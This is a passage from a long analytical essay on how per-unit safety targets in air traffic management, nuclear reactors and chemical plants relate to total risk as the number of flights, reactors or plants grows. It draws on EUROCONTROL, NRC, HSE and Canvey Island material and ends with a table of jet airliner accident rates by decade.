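| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1/3 | Ninefold |

The square law is an approximation because it assumes that extra flights use the same airspace at the same times of day as the existing ones. Encounters grow more slowly if airlines move flights to quiet hours or empty regions, and faster if they crowd into the busiest routes. The law also doesn't apply to accidents that involve one aircraft. For example, the number of aircraft that fly into mountains should rise roughly in proportion to flights, all else being equal. In the navigation study, mid-air collisions make up only about a ninth of the total target for ATM, though runway and taxiway collisions involve pairs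 of aircraft too. ATM as a whole therefore needs to improve by a factor somewhere between the growth in traffic and the square of that growth.

### The tenfold safety goal

The Single European Sky, the EU's plan to unify its fragmented airspace, has a much more ambitious goal than keeping the number of accidents constant. According to IATA, the international airline association, the plan's aims include improving safety performance tenfold and cutting the cost of air traffic management services to airspace users by at least 50%. SESAR is the research programme for the plan's new technology. *2020 Foresight*, by Fowler, Pierce and Perrin, discusses how to assess the safety of SESAR's operating concept and predicts that steady traffic growth will make European airspace increasingly congested.

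A factor of ten is close to the ninefold improvement that tripled traffic would require under the square law, but this doesn't prove that the goal was derived that way. The goal's effect also depends on what has to improve by a factor of ten. If the accident rate per flight falls to a tenth while traffic triples, the yearly number of accidents falls by 70%. If instead the chance that an encounter ends in a collision falls to a tenth, tripled traffic would produce nine times as many encounters, and the yearly number of collisions would fall by only 10%. On this second interpretation, meeting the goal would keep yearly collisions from rising above their original number only until traffic reached 3.2 times its original level.

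How soon such an improvement is needed depends, again, on the forecast. Traffic triples in 21 years at 5.3% annual growth and in about 53 years at 2.1%.

### Can anyone tell whether the target is met?

In 2007, EUROCONTROL counted 14.7 million hours of instrument flight in Europe and one accident with a direct ATM contribution. At the ESARR 4 rate, that much traffic would produce 0.23 such accidents a year. One accident is more than four times the expected number, but a system exactly at the limit would still have a 20% chance of at least one in a year. A year without accidents is equally weak evidence of whether the system meets the limit. EASA recorded no fatal accidents involving ATM in its member states in 2014, but even a system at the limit would have no accidents of the kind ESARR 4 counts in about four years out of five.

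It would take about 13 years without an accident at 2007 traffic levels to be 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. A system at the limit would average about two accidents in ten years, but a system twice as dangerous would still have a one in six chance of producing two or fewer. By the time the accident record was long enough to show whether the rate was below the limit, planners would probably have revised the target.

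Incidents are far more common than accidents and might give an earlier warning, but only if people report them consistently. Brooker (2006), in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting*, described European reporting as patchy and asked whether it was feasible to ensure that systems were demonstrably safe.

EUROCONTROL derived targets for smaller failures, which happen often enough to count within a few years. The 2008 draft suggests a maximum of 10⁻⁵ serious incidents per flight hour, or about 147 a year at 2007 traffic levels. The Flight Safety Foundation cites EUROCONTROL data showing 2,097 cases in 2013 in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, 30 of them classified as "risk-bearing".

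This helps with the shortage of data, but Brooker's worry about reporting remains. Losses of separation rose by almost 17% in 2013, which could mean more danger or more diligent reporting. EASA started its own comparison of incidents in 2010 because reporting had increased so much from 2008. For similar reasons, EUROCONTROL proposed to make only the accident target binding and left the incident figures as a baseline for states to work from.

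The relationship between incidents and accidents is also uncertain. The navigation study used 1,260 British reports of aircraft passing too close to each other. The frequency of these reports fell by 4.5% a year, as fast as the worldwide fatal accident rate. The analysts considered this decline a plausible guide to collision risk, but acknowledged that new collision-avoidance equipment or a change in how near misses were classified could have produced it.

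The 2008 draft avoids part of the problem by treating its figures as design standards, which do not depend on the safety achieved in operation. An engineer can use 10⁻⁸ to work out how reliable a component must be, even if nobody can verify the total for years. But the original promise was about the actual number of accidents, and a design calculation can't show that it has been kept.

For small changes, FABEC accepts measures that people can observe directly. In Brüggen's example, a control tower replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones, which might keep controllers looking at their screens instead of out of the window. Assessors could not detect the effect of such a change in one tower from accident statistics, so they use simulations to compare how long controllers look down before and after the change, and require that the time does not increase.

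## How did total risk become an issue in nuclear power?

EUROCONTROL could start from a count of past accidents, but American nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had almost no accidents to count. About 50 commercial power reactors were running in the United States, and reactors of their type had operated for some 200 reactor-years without a fuel melt. Engineers therefore had to calculate the likelihood of a melt from the rates of pump failure, valve failure and human error.

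The best-known attempt is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed it. His team put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They multiplied this by 100 for the American fleet expected in about 1980, but refused to multiply it by 1,000 for the year 2000.

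### From one reactor to a hundred

The team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it, so analysts can estimate the probability of failure for a system that has never failed as a whole. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100 (both numbers are invented). That path leads to a melt once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team examined thousands of paths and combined the probabilities of those that ended in a melt.

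Two hundred reactor-years of operation were too few to test the result well. Even if every reactor had a 1 in 100 chance of a meltdown each year, there was a 13% chance that none would occur in that time. The team estimated that the probabilities in its charts of fatal nuclear accidents were uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

If each of a hundred reactors has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a melt each year, their combined chance is 1 in 200 a year, the figure the team published. Over 40 years, the chance would be about 18%. But the team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactivity. They thought the most likely melt would kill nobody, and only about one in 150 melts would kill ten or more people soon afterwards.

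How worrying a large fleet looks therefore depends on which outcome one counts:

| Event | One reactor, chance per year | 100 reactors | 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| People relocated from 20 square miles | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Ten or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

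The team published the figures for one reactor and all of those for 100 except the relocation figure. The figures for 1,000 come from the multiplication that the team rejected.

The team compared the risk from 100 reactors with other national hazards. A reactor accident with 1,000 or more early deaths was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many people in an American town. An aeroplane crash that deadly was 500 times more likely. The comparison leaves out cancers that would appear years later. Without them, even 1,000 reactors would have looked safe next to aeroplanes or earthquakes, but a country with that many reactors could have expected a core melt every 20 years.

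### Why the team would not multiply by a thousand

The team considered it invalid to multiply the rate per reactor by 1,000, because this assumes that the reactors built over the next 25 years will be the same as those under construction in 1975. They argued that accidents per car and per aircraft had generally fallen as manufacturers built more of them and gained experience, and that the reactors then under construction already improved on the ones in the study.

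This is a good reason to treat 1 in 20 as an estimate for a fleet that never improves. It doesn't supply a better number, and the team did not offer one. It also leaves out the old reactors, which would still be running. Suppose the 100 reactors of 1980 keep their original melt rate until 2000, and 900 newer ones join them:

| Melt rate of the 900 newer reactors | Expected melts a year, all 1,000 |
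|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (no improvement) | 0.05, or one in 20 years |
| 1 in 40,000 | 0.028, or one in 36 years |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.0095, or one in 105 years |
| Zero | 0.005, or one in 200 years |

Even if the newer reactors were ten times safer, the fleet would have nearly twice as many melts as the original hundred reactors. Without improvements, the old reactors alone would use up the whole allowance of one melt in 200 years. Keeping the total within that allowance would therefore have required upgrading existing reactors as well as building safer new ones.

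Improvement also depends on somebody paying for it or requiring it. *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, a May 1986 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, accused the NRC of no longer requiring improvements. It describes how the commission rejected changes at Indian Point in New York that its own technical experts had recommended and that would have halved the risk of a severe accident at the country's most heavily populated reactor site. The commission had also declared all existing plants acceptably safe for the foreseeable future and, according to the piece, ended work on new features that could have made a meltdown much less likely. This is a critic's account, but if it is roughly right, the NRC was no longer pushing for the progress that Rasmussen's team had expected.

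Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that a world with thousands of reactors would need a much lower chance of a meltdown in each one. If each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per year, 5,000 reactors would have one every four years on average. Reducing that to one every 200 years, the average for the hundred American reactors in the study, would require an annual chance of 1 in a million per reactor.

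Rasmussen's team thought experience would probably lower the accident rate per reactor as the fleet grew. Weinberg agreed that the rate should fall, but he considered this a condition of having so many reactors.

### What the NRC's safety goals cover

In 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission investigated, and its recommendations led the NRC to write down how safe a reactor should be. A history published by the NRC lists early proposals from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's panel of outside experts, and from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Electric Power Research Institute and the General Atomic Company. The NRC held two workshops in 1981, published a draft in 1982, issued revised goals in March 1983 for a two-year trial and adopted the final policy in 1986.

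The policy sets two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The second goal limits the risk from nuclear power in two ways, and only the first limit rises as the fleet grows. The NRC meant the comparison with competing technologies to be for the same quantity of electricity, so if ten times as many reactors replace ten times as many coal plants, the permitted risk also rises tenfold. The second limit is that nuclear power must not add significantly to the other risks society faces, which do not increase when a utility builds a reactor. Taken literally, this is a total risk budget for nuclear power, and each reactor's share of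 it shrinks as the fleet grows.

The NRC then chose two numerical objectives to measure whether reactors met the goals, and neither one takes account of the size of the fleet:

| Harm | People covered | Limit | Approximate yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death in a reactor accident | Average individual within a mile of the plant boundary | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | 1 in 1.6 million |
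| Death from cancer due to the plant | Population within ten miles | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | 1 in 590,000 |

The yearly chances here are calculated from figures in Rasmussen's study. In 1969, accidents of all kinds killed about one American in 1,600, and his team assumed about 17,000 potentially fatal cancers a year in a population of 10 million.

Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of each plant, and every plant is exactly at the cancer limit. Each plant would then cause 0.17 expected deaths a year, so 100 plants would cause 17 and 400 would cause 68. The objectives also permit more expected deaths at a crowded site such as Indian Point than at a remote one.

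The NRC considered risk to society as well as to individuals. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a revision that the agency's top staff official proposed to the commissioners, keeps most of the 1986 text, including its reasoning on this point. The commissioners believed that protecting individuals "inherently provides substantial societal protection", but they still wanted a limit on societal risk. They measured that risk only among people living near a plant. This works for one plant, since its neighbours bear most of the danger to health, but it cannot show how risks add up across the country.

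Both objectives also count only deaths. An accident that forced thousands of people to leave their homes without killing anyone would not count toward either. Analysts exploring revisions to the goals have since suggested using the number of people relocated as a simple measure of disruption to society.

### The argument over core damage

The goals issued for trial in 1983 also included a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on the chance of a large core melt. The 1986 policy left this limit out of its numerical objectives, but the limit remained as a benchmark for core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel overheats and is severely damaged. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the benchmark to a June 1990 memorandum in which the commissioners called it "very useful" for judging rules meant to prevent accidents.

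The 1986 policy addresses core damage qualitatively, and for the whole fleet. The NRC wanted reasonable assurance that no American plant would suffer severe core damage. Its commissioners were concerned about more than health, because such an accident could also erode public confidence and make the industry's future more unstable and unpredictable. A meltdown at one company's reactor could therefore harm all the other companies, even if the containment held and nobody was hurt.

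As with "extremely improbable" for aircraft, the number matches the wording less well as the fleet grows. If each of a hundred reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per year, the chance of at least one such accident is 1% each year and 33% over 40 years. Few people would call that reasonable assurance that it will not happen. If assurance means a 95% chance of no such accident in 40 years, each of the hundred reactors needs a core damage frequency of about 1 in 78,000 per year. With 400 reactors, each needs about 1 in 312,000.

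Some commissioners did consider the national total. In May 1986, a few weeks after the Chernobyl disaster, Commissioner James Asselstine told a House subcommittee that, at American plants' current level of safety, the country could expect a core meltdown within 20 years. A hundred reactors accumulate 2,000 reactor-years in that time, so one expected meltdown implies a rate of about 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, five times the later benchmark and ten times Rasmussen's estimate. At the benchmark rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in 20 years would be 18%. Asselstine's warning therefore rested mainly on a more pessimistic view of individual reactors. But he expressed it as a national total over a period his listeners could expect to live through, which is more vivid than a rate of 1 in 2,000.

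In separate views published with the 1986 policy, one commissioner also proposed a ceiling for the whole United States of one expected severe core damage accident per 100 years. With 100 reactors, this is the same as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, so it would have made no difference to any operator at the time. With 400 reactors, the limit would have tightened to 1 in 40,000 per reactor-year. A fleet-wide ceiling is easiest to adopt while it still matches the per-unit target, but there is then little pressure to adopt it.

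In August 1996 the ACRS instead recommended making the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a fundamental safety goal, on a par with the limits on deaths. According to an NRC transcript, Professor Apostolakis, a committee member, later said he suspected that this advice had prompted the whole effort to revise the policy. The benchmark would still have been set per reactor-year.

Even so, it met resistance. The NRC staff pointed out that for most plants, 1 in 10,000 would be stricter than the limits on deaths. This fits with Rasmussen's team, who expected most melts to kill nobody. If so, a plant can have a fairly high core damage frequency and still pose little risk to its neighbours. At a public workshop in November 1999, industry representatives objected that the change would in effect create a new and much more conservative safety goal. A representative of the consumer group Public Citizen worried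 that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted that the risk calculations were valid.

As a compromise, the staff proposed keeping the number as a benchmark and making the sentence about no severe core damage at any US plant a formal goal. This would have given the NRC a formal goal for the whole fleet, though not a numerical one. The staff saw no significant disadvantage, but the commissioners refused in June 2000 and told them to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

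An earlier numerical guideline had been dropped for a similar reason. In 1986 the commissioners asked the staff to examine a guideline of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material. In 1993 the staff gave up trying to define a large release, because the guideline would have been stricter than the limits on deaths whichever definition they chose. Even 1,000 reactors that met it would have averaged only one large release in 1,000 years. Deaths among people living near a plant therefore remained the measure of whether it was safe enough, and measures that would have put more weight on rare national events stayed secondary or were dropped.

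### Why a fleet-wide limit is hard to fit into the rules

In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the safety goals in a general sense, when writing or revising regulations, and not to decide on particular licences. An agency can use a national risk total in the same way, when it writes rules for everyone. This weakens the objection that nobody would know whose licence to withdraw if the country exceeded a total risk budget.

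Existing reactors are a bigger obstacle. Under a total budget, every new reactor would shrink each existing reactor's share of the budget, and the NRC would have to order improvements at plants where nothing had changed. Its Backfit Rule restricts such orders. The NRC can order a change if it is needed for adequate protection of the public or to bring the plant into line with its licence or the regulations. Otherwise, the change must substantially increase protection, and the benefit must justify the cost.

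That last test covers one plant at a time. An upgrade that costs $50 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm fails whether the country has 100 reactors or 1,000, because more reactors elsewhere don't change the upgrade's cost or benefit. The result would be different only if the harm from each additional accident rose with the number of accidents, for instance because the public would tolerate one meltdown in a generation but not three.

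The adequate protection standard is also hard to use to limit total risk, because it sets no numerical limit for each plant that could be lowered as the fleet grows. A licence requires "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", and the NRC has traditionally judged this partly by whether a plant complies with a large body of detailed technical rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). Travers explains that the staff did not want to define adequate protection by a number until they had more experience with risk-based methods.

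The ACRS had proposed an upper limit on risk as well as a goal. Above the limit, the NRC would act immediately. Between the limit and the goal, it would weigh the cost of reducing the risk, and below the goal it would require nothing. This structure might have let a regulator control total risk by lowering both the limit and the goal as the number of reactors rose. The staff replied that the Backfit Rule already created three similar regions, and recommended no change.

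One early proposal for nuclear risk criteria allowed for growth in the industry. It set a range of 1,000 to 10,000 person-rems per reactor-year (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose, added up over everyone exposed), but only until about 2000, when the range would need review in light of the industry's size. This would have worked much like EUROCONTROL's promise to revisit its traffic forecast. The United States had about 100 reactors in 2000 instead of 1,000, so a review would have found little growth to correct for.

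### Stricter goals for new reactors

Internationally, new reactors have a stricter target than existing ones. In 1988, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set the target for severe core damage at about 1 in 10,000 per year for existing plants and about 1 in 100,000 per year for future ones. The tenfold reduction would offset a good deal of growth in the number of reactors, but the group based the lower figure on what it considered feasible, describing it as what designers should achieve if they applied all of its safety principles.

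In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted to require advanced reactor designs to comply with the same safety goals as older designs, although the goals were not yet final. According to an NRC transcript, Commissioner Roberts approved but was deeply concerned about committing designers to wording that was still changing. Commissioner Asselstine voted against the requirement.

Governments are again seeking to expand nuclear power. In December 2023, more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at raising American capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The NRC has also written a new licensing framework, Part 53, for reactors of any type. In the version it proposed in October 2024, applicants assess the risk of their own plant, and the required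 level of safety does not change with the number of other plants.

How much this matters depends on the size of the new reactors as well as their safety. Suppose the present American fleet consists of 100 reactors of one gigawatt, each with a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000, and that all of them keep running while the country adds 300 gigawatts:

| New reactors | Core damage frequency of each new reactor | Expected core damage accidents, whole fleet |
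|---|---|---|
| None | – | One in 100 years |
| 300 of one gigawatt | 1 in 10,000 | One in 25 years |
| 300 of one gigawatt | 1 in 100,000 | One in 77 years |
| 3,000 of 0.1 gigawatts | 1 in 10,000 | One in 3 years |
| 3,000 of 0.1 gigawatts | 1 in 100,000 | One in 25 years |

If companies build large reactors that meet the stricter target, the total rises by only 30%. Once the old reactors retire, 400 new ones would have one accident in 250 years, a lower rate than today's fleet has in this example. But if companies build small reactors, the stricter target only offsets the larger number of units, and the country would have as many accidents as with large reactors at the old target. A small reactor contains less radioactive material, so each accident should do less damage to health and land. The effect on public confidence, which the NRC also wanted to protect, is much harder to predict.

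## What happens when several hazards share one site or district?

Most large reactors already share a site with other reactors, and companies that plan small reactors often intend to put several on one site. An operator that assesses its reactors one at a time can miss that their risks add up for the people who live near all of them, and that one earthquake, flood or power failure can affect every reactor at once.

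### Two reactors, with and without a shared cause

Suppose two reactors stand side by side, and an assessment of each one on its own gives a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. The total for the site depends on how the two are connected:

| Connection between the reactors | At least one damaged | Both damaged | Expected damaged reactors per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 100 million years | 2.0 |
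| A tenth of each reactor's risk comes from events that strike both | Once in 5,300 years | Once in 100,000 years | 2.0 |
| All of the risk comes from events that strike both | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years | 2.0 |
| No shared events, but damage spreads to the neighbour one time in five | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 25,000 years | 2.4 |

In the first three cases, each reactor's true accident frequency is 1 in 10,000, so assessing each reactor separately would not reveal any difference between the sites. As with the Dutch dike rings, a shared cause leaves the expected number of accidents unchanged but makes a double accident more likely, here by a factor of up to 10,000. A double accident can release twice as much radioactivity as a single one, while the same crews have to respond to both reactors.

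The last case differs because the separate assessments are wrong even for a single reactor. An accident at one reactor can spread to its neighbour, which raises the frequency of damage at each to an average of 1.2 times in 10,000 years.

People living near a site with several reactors face the sum of the reactors' risks, whether or not the reactors fail together. If a reactor exactly at the NRC's cancer objective adds 0.1% to the neighbours' cancer risk, eight such reactors on one site add about 0.8%.

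### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut its external power supply. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the switchgear. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 had been running, and the fuel in all three melted within days.

Accidents at some reactors also made conditions worse at others. A hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that crews had laid to save neighbouring reactors. Reactor 4 had no fuel in its core, but hydrogen from reactor 3 entered its building through connected ventilation pipes and exploded, wrecking the building.

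Shared equipment also helped. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived, and workers used it to power both reactors 5 and 6 and bring them safely to cold shutdown. A ban on connections between reactors would have prevented workers from powering reactor 5 this way. Under international design standards, each reactor should instead have its own safety systems, with the means to connect them if that makes the plant safer.

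Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. They count as three events against a target per reactor-year but as one against a target per site-year, even though the accident was far worse than a single meltdown.

### How nuclear regulators have treated whole sites

The NRC had considered the question years before Fukushima because of proposals for plants made of many small modules. In 2003 its staff suggested that these designs account for the combined risk of their reactors, and the commissioners asked for more detail on the options and their effects. In 2005 the staff proposed limiting the combined risk of new reactors on a site to the level meant for a single plant. The NRC's outside advisers, the ACRS, went further, arguing that the health objectives should apply to the site as a whole. That would have been awkward at an existing site, where old reactors might already have accounted for much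 of the allowed risk.

The commissioners adopted neither idea as policy. In 2006, the agency asked for public comments on combined risk as part of a planned set of rules for all reactor types, but it postponed the whole project in 2007.

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to have equipment and plans to cool every reactor on a site at once after a loss of power. The order directly addresses the shared cause, and inspectors can check compliance, but it doesn't limit the site's total risk. The commissioners also approved a detailed risk study of Vogtle, a site in Georgia that then had two working reactors. The study was to include accidents involving both reactors and their spent fuel.

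Canada had a stronger reason to look at whole sites, because its large stations have four or more reactors that share safety systems, including a building designed to draw in escaping steam. Ontario Power Generation delivered a whole-site assessment of its Pickering station in 2017 at the Canadian regulator's request. Canadian rules also require risk assessments to consider effects between reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency published a method for multi-reactor assessments in 2019. Analysts can use such a method to estimate a site's total risk, but a government still has to set the limit.

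For a small modular plant, a limit on core damage frequency is much stricter if it applies to the whole plant than if it applies to each module. If six modules each have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year and fail independently, the plant's frequency is about 1 in 17,000 per year. To keep the whole plant at 1 in 100,000, each module would have to reach 1 in 600,000. American applicants must analyse the systems that their modules share and how the modules could affect one another. The Licensing Modernization Project, an industry method that the NRC staff has endorsed for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, expresses accident frequencies per plant-year. A plant can include several modules under this method, so each added module uses up part of a shared allowance.

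The NRC's proposed Part 53 framework is less definite. The staff's draft would have required every applicant to meet the health objectives from the 1986 safety goals. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the commissioners rejected this and decided that applicants should propose and justify their own risk measure. A measure for the whole plant would capture the combined risk of its modules, but core damage frequency per reactor would not.

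In May 2025 the NRC approved NuScale's design for six modules in one building. That month, the executive order that called for 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity gave the agency until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. The United States has ways to assess a plant with many modules, but no general numerical limit on core damage for a whole site.

### Adding up the risks on Canvey Island

Chemical planners had tried to add up the risks of neighbouring plants much earlier. Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had about 33,000 residents in the 1970s. It also had a liquefied natural gas terminal and two tank farms, with refineries and a fertiliser plant nearby on the mainland. Two companies had permission to build refineries on the island. After a public inquiry into one of these permissions, the government asked for a study of the "totality of risks" in the area.

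HSE published the inquiry in June 1978. A minister told the British Parliament that it was the first of its kind in the country and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978). The UK Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate did the technical work. Its analysts listed the serious events that could happen at each installation and on the ships, roads, railways and pipelines between them, such as a large release of ammonia, hydrogen fluoride or liquefied gas. They estimated how likely each event was and how many people it would harm. They then added up the results to get the chance that a major accident would kill a person living in a given place, and the chance of accidents with many casualties.

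Lees (1982), in *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants*, contrasts the Canvey study with Rasmussen's reactor study. The Canvey team needed hardly any fault trees because tanks had burst and pipelines had broken before, so it could use historical failure rates.

The team also examined how an accident might spread, for example if fragments of an exploding tank pierced other tanks and pipes. HSE found that none of the companies had systematically examined the few events that could harm people in the surrounding community, so a regulator would have had no separate assessments to add together.

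The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, reported the main results in a debate (Hansard, 1978). People in the area faced three times as much risk as people elsewhere in the country, and the gas terminal accounted for about a third of the total risk from existing installations. The recommended improvements would cut the risk by half, and probably by three quarters. HSE later estimated that after improvements, the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties would be about 1 in 5,000 a year.

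HSE concluded that no plant had to close and that the new refineries could go ahead if their owners made certain changes. In 1979 the government accepted HSE's assessment of the existing plants. According to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979), British Gas had emptied a liquefied petroleum gas pipeline and was reducing its stocks of the gas from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000. HSE advised against new housing estates within about a kilometre of the hazardous installations, though the council could still allow individual houses between existing houses. One of the two companies shelved its half-built refinery for commercial reasons, and the government promised to reopen the inquiry into the other refinery.

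HSE argued that with all the improvements in place, Canvey would be safer than in 1978 even if every proposed development went ahead. This argument treats the old total risk as the limit and lets new developments use up part of the reduction made at existing plants. Braine called the conclusion "lunatic". His constituents had never agreed to the old total, and they wanted to keep the whole reduction. HSE's calculation may have been right, but it didn't determine who was entitled to the improvement. Braine also pointed out that the refineries would add 65,000 movements of hazardous material a year to the 56,000 already on the island's roads.

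Braine raised technical objections too, arguing that an average over an area nine miles long hides the higher risk to people next to the terminal. If a tenth of the residents faced ten times the national risk and the rest faced 2.2 times, the average would still be about three times. The minister replied that the team had assessed separate areas, five of them on the island and fairly close to the installations. Braine also thought the team had neglected evacuation. The only two roads off the island met at a single roundabout, so a gas cloud there could block everybody's way out.

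Other critics thought the estimated risks were too high. HSE had told the team to err on the side of pessimism. The probabilities and the numbers of casualties were each unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten, but if both were ten times too high, the expected number of casualties would be a hundred times too high. HSE commissioned more work, and for the second report, in 1981, the analysts revised the method and estimated rather lower risks, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. Some of the apparent fall in risk after 1978 may therefore have come from the change of method.

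In 1991 a British committee on the transport of dangerous goods used the Canvey figures to set a limit for other places. The most a local community should have to tolerate was a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident with 500 deaths. The limit line had a slope of 1, so accidents with a tenth as many deaths could be ten times as frequent, which allowed an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 500 years. The committee applied this limit to a whole port, however many operators it had. For ports that handled less cargo than Canvey, it also set a lower level, in proportion to their tonnage, at which their risks would need special study. The committee could not decide on a limit for the whole country.

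### Limits for an area and for each plant

New South Wales has both kinds of limit. In the 1980s, state planners studied Sydney's Botany and Randwick industrial complex, along with nearby Port Botany. Like the Canvey team, they estimated the combined risk of all the installations and the resulting risk at nearby homes.

Under the state's planning guidance, revised in 2011, a new hazardous plant in an existing complex must not add more than 1 in a million a year to the risk of death at the nearest homes. Planners also consider the cumulative risk from the whole complex. Where the risk at existing homes is above 10 in a million a year, the guidance calls for safety reviews and risk reduction at the plants responsible, with a target for the area. An existing plant can therefore be asked to reduce its risk partly because of the risks from its neighbours.

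This is less common in Europe. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, sets the same risk limits for new and existing plants, but applies them to each establishment separately. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix (2022), two Flemish officials, point out in *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source* that such limits don't cap the total risk. They expect population growth around existing plants to raise the total more than new plants would. Flanders does require an operator to agree with surrounding establishments on how to share information about the danger if the contour for a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death crosses the plant's boundary, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*.

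### The last applicant

An area limit creates a problem for whoever arrives last. Suppose a district caps total risk at its nearest homes at 5 in a million a year, and each plant may contribute up to 1 in a million. Five plants are already there, each at its limit. A sixth plant of the same design would pass the individual test but raise the total to 6 in a million. The authority can refuse it, although it is no more dangerous than the others. It can ask all six to reduce their risk by a sixth, which means reopening five permits. Or it can find the plant where improvements are cheapest and arrange funding for them.

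Without a limit on the total risk in an area, regulators can keep permitting plants that each meet their own limit. HSE recognised in its planning advice that small risks add up. In the 15 years to the early 1990s, it assessed more than 5,000 proposals for buildings near hazardous plants. Each one added very little to the national risk, but without control they would eventually have added a significant amount together.

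New buildings near a plant can use up its risk limit even if they aren't hazardous themselves. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix discuss a "bucket of risk", where the bucket's size is the limit on the plant's societal risk and every new building nearby helps fill it. If offices have already filled it, the authority has to refuse a school, however badly the district needs one. Developers who see the bucket filling may also rush to build first. For these reasons, HSE deliberately judges each proposal by itself. This leaves room for useful projects but allows the total risk around a plant to exceed what a new plant would be permitted.

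The chemical works in Toulouse moved away from the growing city four times between 1675 and the First World War, then stayed where they were while the urban area's population grew tenfold. An explosion at the works in 2001 killed about 30 people.

Hong Kong tries to manage the combined risk in advance. A company that wants to build a hazardous plant must study present and future development around the site, and the authorities can rezone land or change building plans to keep the risk acceptable. This approach works best where a government controls land use and can predict what the district will need, but it also reserves room for projects that may never be built.

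Existing plants usually have an advantage over proposed ones because closing a terminal costs far more than refusing a permit. In Hansard's *Liquefied Gas Storage*, Braine asked why HSE had refused 1,200 tons of gas storage at Flixborough, where a chemical plant had exploded in 1974, but allowed ten times as much to remain at Canvey, near many more people. Even the 3,000 tons planned for Canvey was two and a half times the amount refused. This difference in treatment is reasonable if the aim is to reduce risk at the lowest cost, but it does little to protect people who live beside the older site.

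HSE had the same difficulty with reactors. In 1988 it suggested that a programme of modern British reactors might just be tolerable if it caused one considerable accident in 10,000 years. With 20 reactors, the limit for each would have been one such accident in 200,000 years, and adding a 21st would have tightened the limit for all of them. By 1992 HSE had dropped the programme limit and decided to apply a limit to each plant instead. It still thought there must be some maximum tolerable number of reactors, but competing companies would propose them one at a time, and nobody knew how safe future designs would be.

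## Do units become safer fast enough to offset their growing number?

Rasmussen's team refused to multiply its core-melt rate by 1,000 because it expected later reactors to be safer than the first ones. Jet airliners are the best evidence for that kind of expectation. Airlines now make more than four times as many jet flights a year as in the 1970s, with about a third as many fatal accidents. But most of the fall in accidents came after the 1990s, and until then safety had improved only slightly faster than traffic grew. Reactors have had so few core melts that nobody can tell from the accident record whether melts have become rarer.

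### How steep the improvement has to be

A learning curve can express the effect of experience, with the accident rate falling by a fixed fraction, f, each time the total number of flights ever made doubles. If traffic grows by the same percentage every year, that total doubles in the same time as yearly traffic. Each doubling then multiplies the yearly number of accidents by 2 × (1 − f).

If the accident rate per unit falls by 20% each time the number of units doubles, the yearly number of accidents rises by 60% with each doubling. To keep the number of accidents constant, the rate has to halve each time. An industry can therefore learn from experience for decades and still have more accidents every year.

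### Jet airliners since the 1970s

Jets have done better than that since the 1970s, though not steadily:

| Period | Flights a year (millions) | Fatal accidents a year | Fatal accidents per million flights | Deaths on board a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 8.1 | 12.1 | 1.49 | 762 |
| 1980s | 11.0 | 10.5 | 0.95 | 587 |
| 1990s | 15.6 | 10.5 | 0.67 | 658 |
| 2000s | 23.1 | 7.7 | 0.33 | 512 |
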